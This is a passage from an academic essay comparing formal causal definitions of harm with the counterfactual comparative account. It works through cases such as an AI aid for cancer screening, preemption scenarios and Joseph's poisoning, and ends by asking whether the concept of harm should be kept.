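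The result depends more on the chances of discovery than on the penalty of −30. If people found out about every effect in the table, the last column would contribute +0.135 per patient instead of −0.248, and the AI would clearly be worth using. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, whereas nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to see whether the AI deserves the credit.

The clinic's calculation therefore does not measure harm to patients, but an agent that cared only about patients might also reject the AI. Suppose the utilities that Lehner and Yeo assign to diagnoses represent patients' interests, and the default is the clinician working alone. The AI then has an expected benefit of 0.48 and an expected harm of 0.26. An agent with a harm aversion above about 0.85 would reject it, even though it would reduce both kinds of error across patients as a whole.

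Changing how people use the AI can remove much of the conflict. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the clinician accepts the AI's reading whenever the AI is confident and otherwise decides alone. In another, she ignores every reading of "no cancer" and so never misses a cancer because of the AI. Ignoring these readings reduces the improvement in diagnoses from 0.078 to 0.066 in the setting where the AI and the clinician disagree most often, but almost eliminates the clinic's losses from errors blamed on the AI. If the AI also explains its readings in uncertain cases, diagnoses improve further, but the explanations sometimes lead the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

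Reviewers also have to guess what the clinician would have done alone. Lehner and Yeo expect them to overestimate how well the clinician would have done, because a tumour looks obvious once someone knows where it is. Reviewers who make this mistake would blame the AI for cancers that the clinician would have missed anyway.

### Problem cases outside the tests

All of these systems compare an action with one default to check whether the default would have led to a better result, and none of them searches for other facts to hold fixed. The default-utility definition gives the same figures as the default-action definition when there are only two outcomes, the default utility is that of the better outcome, and the only alternative is the default action. The experiments with prediction sets therefore provide no evidence for choosing between the two definitions.

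A system with only two outcomes also can't represent a small injury that prevents a larger one, as when the self-driving car steers into the fence. In the photograph experiments, mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for a truck. Straitouri and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences. Such weights would matter a great deal in medicine, where a list that leads a doctor to confuse two mild infections is much less dangerous than one that leads her to overlook a cancer.

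Using the unaided human as the default also decides, without argument, whether omissions count as harm. In the screening example, the AI and the unaided clinician both miss 30 cancers per 1,000 patients, and none of these count as harm by the AI. The family in the earlier case of the missed tumour could object that a better program would have found it, but the calculation does not compare the AI with a better program.

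Preemption could arise in a hospital that uses two programs, each of which would lead a doctor to reject a diagnosis she would have made alone. If a tester switches off either program, the other still misleads her. Comparing each program with the hospital's current practice, which includes the other program, would therefore show no harm from either. Testing both together against the unaided doctor would detect the harm but would not show how much of it to attribute to each program.

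People's unaided performance may also change over time. If doctors who train with a program become worse at diagnosing without it, they will get fewer cases right alone, and the program's measured harm will fall even if it makes the same mistakes.

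## What the definitions show about the counterfactual comparative account

The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) needs only one comparison to determine whether an event harmed someone. The formal definitions also need a default, a list of available actions and sometimes a set of causal paths. These additions revise the CCA rather than defend its original form, and there is a short argument that some addition is unavoidable.

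### The argument from identical cases

1. Some pairs of cases have the same causal equations and the same utilities.
2. We judge that someone suffered harm in one case but not in the other.
3. So no definition that uses only equations and utilities can agree with all our judgements.
4. A definition that does agree must take some further input, which often comes from norms about what people owe each other or usually do.

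Beckers and colleagues reason this way about the golf clubs and the tip, and Richens and colleagues do the same with the thief and the mercy shot.

Northcott gives another pair of cases in *Harm and causation*. In the first, a hotel gives every new guest a coupon for a free drink. You return your unused coupon, the receptionist hands it to the next guest, and the drink makes him ill. If you had kept the coupon, the receptionist would have given him another one. In the second, from Hanser, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same. Most people say the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper but you did not harm the guest.

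Let X be 1 if you return the coupon, or if the loan shark attacks. Let B be 1 if the backup comes into play, so that B = 1 − X. The victim suffers if X = 1 or B = 1. These equations fit both stories, and every definition treats the two alike unless someone changes its inputs:

| | Coupon | Loan shark |
|---|---|---|
| Usual judgement | no harm | harm |
| CCA | no harm | no harm |
| Default-action definition, all paths open | no harm | no harm |
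| Default-action definition, path to the backup blocked | harm | harm |
| Default-utility definition, default of being well | harm | harm |

### Could a fuller model tell the cases apart?

One could reply that the equations leave out a relevant difference. Your coupon reaches the guest only through the receptionist's choice, whereas the loan shark breaks the legs himself. If we add a variable for her choice and block every path that runs through other people's actions, the harm is 0 for the coupon and 1 for the loan shark's attack. But the same rule would also assign a harm of 0 to a program that advises a doctor to give a lethal dose.

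Extra detail helps less with the golf clubs. Suppose we add a variable for whether the recipient has paid. Payment lowers Bob's bank balance whether or not the clerk hands over the clubs, so her refusal leaves Bob worse off by exactly as much as Batman's leaves Robin. To use the new variable, a definition would need a rule about what payment entitles people to, such as "if the recipient has paid, the default is to hand over the clubs".

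A modeller can always find some detail that distinguishes two real cases, so the first premise is true only of simplified models. But the argument still works with the weaker claim that some details affect our judgements without changing how much the person loses.

### Could the judgements be mistaken?

Bradley thinks our judgements about harm are "muddied by moralizing" (quoted in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*) because we call an act harmful more readily if we think it wrong. On this view, American and European diners who leave no tip cost their waiters the same amount, but only the Americans behave badly. Someone who accepts this can keep the CCA without adding a default, as Hanna and Feit do when they conclude that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs.

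Moralizing can't explain every such pair, however. Suppose one farmer plants in a region where it rains every spring, and another plants in a desert, hoping for a freak storm. No rain falls, and they lose identical crops. Nobody did anything wrong in either case, yet it is natural to say that the dry weather harmed the first farmer and odd to say that it harmed the second, because rain is normal only in the first farmer's region.

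This example fits research that Northcott cites on how people pick out causes. People tend to name whatever is statistically rare (the dropped match rather than the oxygen in the air), morally notable (the drunk driver rather than the bad weather) or malfunctioning (the short circuit rather than the electricity). If our judgements about harm are mistaken, the mistake comes from norms in general. Northcott suggests developing and testing a theory of such errors, but does not claim that anyone has established one.

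Johansson and Risberg give a different reason to doubt the second premise. They find it unclear whether Batman's decision harmed Robin, because it stopped Robin's well-being from rising but left him no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. They think it may be most reasonable to suspend judgement. If so, the golf clubs and tip cases are a weaker pair than they first appear. The coupon and loan shark cases provide a clearer contrast.

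### Where the further input comes from

Richens and colleagues think the default action is part of the question. Whether a treatment was effective, for example, depends on whether it is compared with no treatment or with a rival drug. Beckers and colleagues object that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. But a trial can use any treatment as its control, and each choice gives a true answer to a different question. The objection is stronger when harm has to be judged under a law or by a program and nobody has specified the comparison.

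Sometimes the facts of the story determine the relevant alternative. In another of Northcott's examples, a captain shouts "fire!" to an assistant, and the noise warns their victim, who ducks and survives. In one version, a surging crowd was about to carry the victim to safety, and the captain shouted as a last resort. The relevant alternative is silence, so the shout did not benefit her. In the other version, he was about to give a silent signal but shouted on impulse. Compared with the signal, the shout saved her life. (In his closing summary, Northcott says that the shout did not benefit her in this version either, which contradicts his analysis.) Neither answer depends on what the captain ought to have done.

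Norms do decide which comparison we make in Northcott's version of the unwatered plants, in which the owner had left them in a friend's care. Neither the friend nor the Queen of England watered the plants, and the loss depends in the same way on both omissions. But we compare what happened with a world where the friend waters the plants, rather than one where the Queen does, because the friend was responsible for them.

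When the norm is a moral one, a default based on duty comes close to presupposing that harming is wrong. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, lists avoiding this presupposition among Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz the view that harm depends on rights and duties and so cannot help to explain them.

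So the fourth premise is right that definitions need a further input if we trust our judgements, and that norms often supply it. But the input need not be moral, and a user who states the comparison explicitly doesn't need a norm.

### The first definition as a contrastive account

Some philosophers, including Norcross, hold that harm always involves a contrast. Carlson formulates a contrastive version of the counterfactual comparative account, on which doing one action rather than another harms a person if and only if she would have been better off with the other.

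When outcomes are certain and every path is open, this is exactly the condition under which the default-action definition gives a positive harm, with the default as the contrast. The original CCA is the special case in which the default is whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Richens and colleagues regard their definition as a version of the CCA and call the freedom to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault" of that account. But philosophers who think there are plain facts about which acts harm people, as *Some Acts Really Harm* argues, will see it as a different theory.

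Path-specific harm departs further from the CCA. When we block the arrow from Alice's robbery to Eve's, we compare Bob's loss with a situation in which nobody robs him. The CCA instead compares it with what would have happened if Alice had left him alone, in which case Eve would have robbed him.

Replacing the closest possible world with an intervention is a clearer improvement. In a case from *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked this belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the CCA implies that the belief harms him. In a causal model, intervening on the belief does not change the pain that produced it, so the harm is zero under either formal definition.

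### How bad was Joseph's death?

In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) describes a harder case of this kind. An army threatens to torture everyone in a town for life unless the townspeople execute one person and leave the body outside the walls by midnight. A lottery selects Joseph, and the townspeople poison him. He suffers terribly before he dies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain before his death is worth −5 to him, the rest of a normal life 50, and a life of torture −30. The harm of the death then depends on what we imagine in its place:

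| What we compare with the actual events | Value to Joseph | Harm of his death |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | −5 | |
| The lottery selects someone else | 50 | 55 |
| Joseph survives the poison, and the army tortures everyone | −35 | −30 |
| Joseph survives the poison, and the army still spares the town | 45 | 50 |

The second row includes the pain of the poison in the harm of the death. The third implies that Joseph's early death was a benefit worth 30, which Pitcovski finds implausible in most contexts. He argues that flexibility about which parts of the past to hold fixed does not help, because the CCA still cannot count the death as very bad for Joseph without including the earlier pain.

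A causal model excludes the second row, because intervening on the death leaves the lottery as it was. The default-action definition gives the third row when every path is open. The fourth row holds fixed that the army spared the town, which happened after the death, and gives 50, the value of the life that Joseph lost. Path-specific harm can produce this figure. If a normal life is the default, the default-utility definition also implies that the death harmed him, though not strictly. Both definitions go beyond the CCA to reach this answer. The third row is still useful for someone who takes the poisoning as given and asks whether Joseph was better off dying.

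Pitcovski's own proposal measures an event's harm by how bad the states it explains are overall. In *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) ask whether an event can explain a state's absence only if the state would have obtained without the event. They argue that either answer causes problems for the account. The two formal definitions differ on nearly the same question, since the basic version of one requires but-for dependence and the other doesn't.

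### The second definition as a causal account

The default-utility definition is a kind of causal account that adds a contrast and measures badness against a default. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* presents several objections to causal accounts from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's "Causal Accounts of Harming", along with some new ones. The definition handles some of these objections better than others.

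Some accounts of harm require the bad state to be bad in itself. The objection is that they would count a painless killing as harmless, because being dead is not usually thought to be painful or unpleasant. The default-utility definition avoids this by giving death a low utility. Someone who thinks, like Hanser, that the dead have no level of well-being will reject assigning death any utility. Northcott replies that we already treat death as worse than a good life and better than a very bad one, which puts it somewhere on the scale.

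Johansson and Risberg also object to contrastive accounts such as Bontly's. In their example, Batman gives Robin a very good set that contains one golf club. Batman could instead have given him an even better set of two clubs, or nothing. His gift, rather than no gift, causes Robin to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. Suppose that in the closest world where Robin owns an even number, he has the better set. The account then implies that giving Robin a club, rather than nothing, harmed him.

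The formal definition avoids this because it compares complete outcomes and works forwards from the action. Giving nothing would have left Robin with no clubs, and so worse off. Giving the better set is a separate alternative, and comparing the actual gift with it does satisfy H2. The gift is harmless only because H1 fails under a sensible default, such as having no clubs.

Harm without causation is harder to handle. When certain nerve fibres fire in Batman's body, the firing may amount to his being in pain rather than cause it. Johansson and Risberg think the firing harms him, although it causes nothing further. A modeller could write an equation that makes the pain depend on the firing, and the calculation would give the right answer. But H2 requires a cause and its effect, and the equation would no longer describe one. The default-action definition handles a related case better. Robin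 strongly desires not to wear synthetic clothes but wears them anyway. The definition's utility function can depend directly on the action, so wearing them can be bad for Robin even if it has no effects.

The definition has mixed results on the cases already discussed. It matches the critics' verdict on Barney's pills but not on Many Threats. However, if the default is a healthy life, it implies that the first of Batman's hundred fans strictly harms him by treating his disease, which is hard to defend.

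### Harm and reasons to avoid it

If one option would harm you and another would not, you have some self-interested reason to choose the second. Carlson considers this a platitude and argues that the CCA violates it.

In his example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins you $1,000, and hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, though you can't reliably hit the ring. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and a miss wins nothing. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, so the CCA implies that hitting board 1 harms you. If you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed, so the CCA implies that hitting board 2 benefits you. But you have no reason to prefer board 2.

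The trouble comes from changing the comparison from one option to the next. A fixed default removes it:

| Compared with | Hitting board 1 ($1,000) | Hitting board 2 ($100) |
|---|---|---|
| What would otherwise have happened (CCA) | harm of $200 | benefit of $100 |
| Winning nothing | benefit of $1,000 | benefit of $100 |
| Hitting board 1 | neither | harm of $900 |
| Hitting board 2 | benefit of $900 | neither |

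This holds for any default that does not depend on the action being assessed, provided outcomes are certain and all paths are open. If one action harms you and another does not, the first leaves you below the default outcome and the second leaves you at or above it, so the second is better for you. The definition of Richens and colleagues meets the condition on defaults because it lets the default vary with circumstances but not with the action being assessed.

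Klocksiem's appeal to context lacks this restriction. Carlson points out that people might attend only to the ring when they assess board 1 and only to a miss when they assess board 2. The CCA would then give the same bad result, and your reasons would not have changed.

Carlson also considers comparing every action with the best one available. This "maximizing" account gives the right verdict in the darts case, but it implies that someone who kindly gives a stranger $1,000 harms her if he could have given $2,000. Carlson also finds the account arbitrary, since one could just as easily say that only the worst alternative is harmful. Beckers and colleagues use the same condition for harm in their translation of the CCA, so their definition improves partly on what Carlson treats as a revision of the CCA. Their default utility avoids his objection about the stranger if her default is to receive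 nothing.

### The price of solving preemption

The default-utility definition almost preserves the link between harm and reasons, since a harmless option is never worse for you than a harmful one. The harmful option leaves you below the default. If the harmless option leaves you at or above the default, it is better. If it also leaves you below the default, the harmful option cannot be better, because choosing the harmless one would then have caused the worse outcome and would count as harm too.

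However, the definition can count an act as harmful even when the alternative is equally bad. Suppose Bob can drop his golf clubs in a river just before Eve steals them. If he drops them, we can hold fixed that Eve did not take them, so the definition implies that he harmed himself. If he keeps them, Eve takes them, and keeping them does not harm him. By the platitude that people have a reason of self-interest not to harm themselves, Bob has such a reason not to drop the clubs, although he loses them either way.

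Path-specific harm can favour a worse option. Steering the self-driving car into the fence has a direct harm of 0.5, while doing nothing has none if it is the default. Bob would then have a reason to prefer doing nothing, even though it leads to the more severe crash.

The conflict over equally bad outcomes also arises outside the formal definitions. Anyone who says that the first of two sufficient events harmed the victim, and that avoiding it would not have harmed him, must accept either that he can have a reason to avoid a harm when avoiding it gains him nothing, or that the platitude has exceptions. The simplest version of the CCA keeps the platitude in such cases only by denying that the first event was harmful. Having a reason to avoid a harm when avoiding it gains the victim nothing is less strange if the reason is moral, since many people think Alice should not rob Bob even if Eve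 certainly will.

The contrastive view faces another problem, which Carlson takes from Bradley. Almost every action is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. If harm is always relative to a contrast, people can hardly avoid harming, and nobody can obey a rule against it. Fixing a default solves this, because an agent can always obey a rule against doing worse than the default by taking the default action, but a bad default makes the rule a bad one.

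Another response is to accept that harm matters less than most people think. According to the publisher's description of *Bad Things*, Feit doubts that there are reasons against harming as such that are so strong that only unusual circumstances can override them. This view is easier to combine with the CCA, though *Feit on the normative importance of harm* argues that an earlier defence he gave along these lines fails. It would also undermine the case for the harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues, in which a large λ gives losses extra weight just because they are harms. A designer who agreed with Feit would have little reason to set λ far above zero.

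### Whether to keep the concept

Bradley thinks the concept of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things released. He thinks we still have reasons to avoid making people worse off, but that moral theories should state those reasons without appealing to harm.

Johansson and Risberg reply that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely, and that neither causation nor counterfactuals can fully capture this. For example, a stock market crash can be bad for the economy even if another crash would have followed without it, and an expert's belief that the economy is in trouble does not damage it. They also deny that the variety of harms makes the concept of harm a jumble. The concept of murder, for instance, is useful because it picks out what the many ways of murdering someone have in common.

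Johansson and Risberg's account avoids many counterexamples because it leaves "adversely affect" unanalysed, but this also means a program cannot calculate with it. They suspect that no single relation lies behind the term, and that causes matter in some cases and counterfactuals or other facts in others. They argue that Bradley's point about moralizing, that moral opinions can distort judgements about harm, should help anyone defining harm by giving them a reason to dismiss inconvenient judgements. But they also expect people who find it clear that an act harmed someone to find it equally clear that the act adversely affected that person. If moral opinions distort the first judgement, they probably distort the second too, so the account offers no way to tell which judgements to dismiss.

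They also reject the idea that harm depends on context. Whether a man is tall depends on whether we compare him with his colleagues or with basketball players, but a mosquito bite is harmful even in a conversation about death. The bite example shows that a small harm is still a harm when people are discussing larger ones. It doesn't test whether the alternative we use for comparison can vary with context, because everyone compares the bite with not being bitten.

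The open default, which Beckers and colleagues consider a feature of their definition, helps locate disagreements such as the one over the missed tumour. The definition still rules out some verdicts whatever the default. If no alternative could have left a patient better off, with or without other facts held fixed, no default makes the doctor's choice harmful. No single default counts Eve's robbery as harmful but not Batman's failure to prevent it by giving Robin the clubs. Without such limits, the definition would have no counterexamples. Path-specific harm has weaker limits, because the user can choose both the default and the paths.

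But showing where people disagree does not settle who is right. Beckers and colleagues say that applying their definition requires guidelines for choosing variables and defaults, and that to their knowledge nobody had discussed how to choose default values. Until someone provides them, a court that adopted the definition would have to make these decisive choices itself.

For software, much of what Bradley wanted has already happened. "Expected loss compared with no treatment" and "cause of an outcome below adequate care" are precise quantities, and a system that uses them would behave the same if its designers deleted the word "harm". Moral theorists could also drop the word, but they would then have to defend each comparison openly. Judges can't drop it so easily, because statutes use it, but they can still state which comparison they are making, for instance whether a patient did worse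 than she would have with a competent human reading of her scan.
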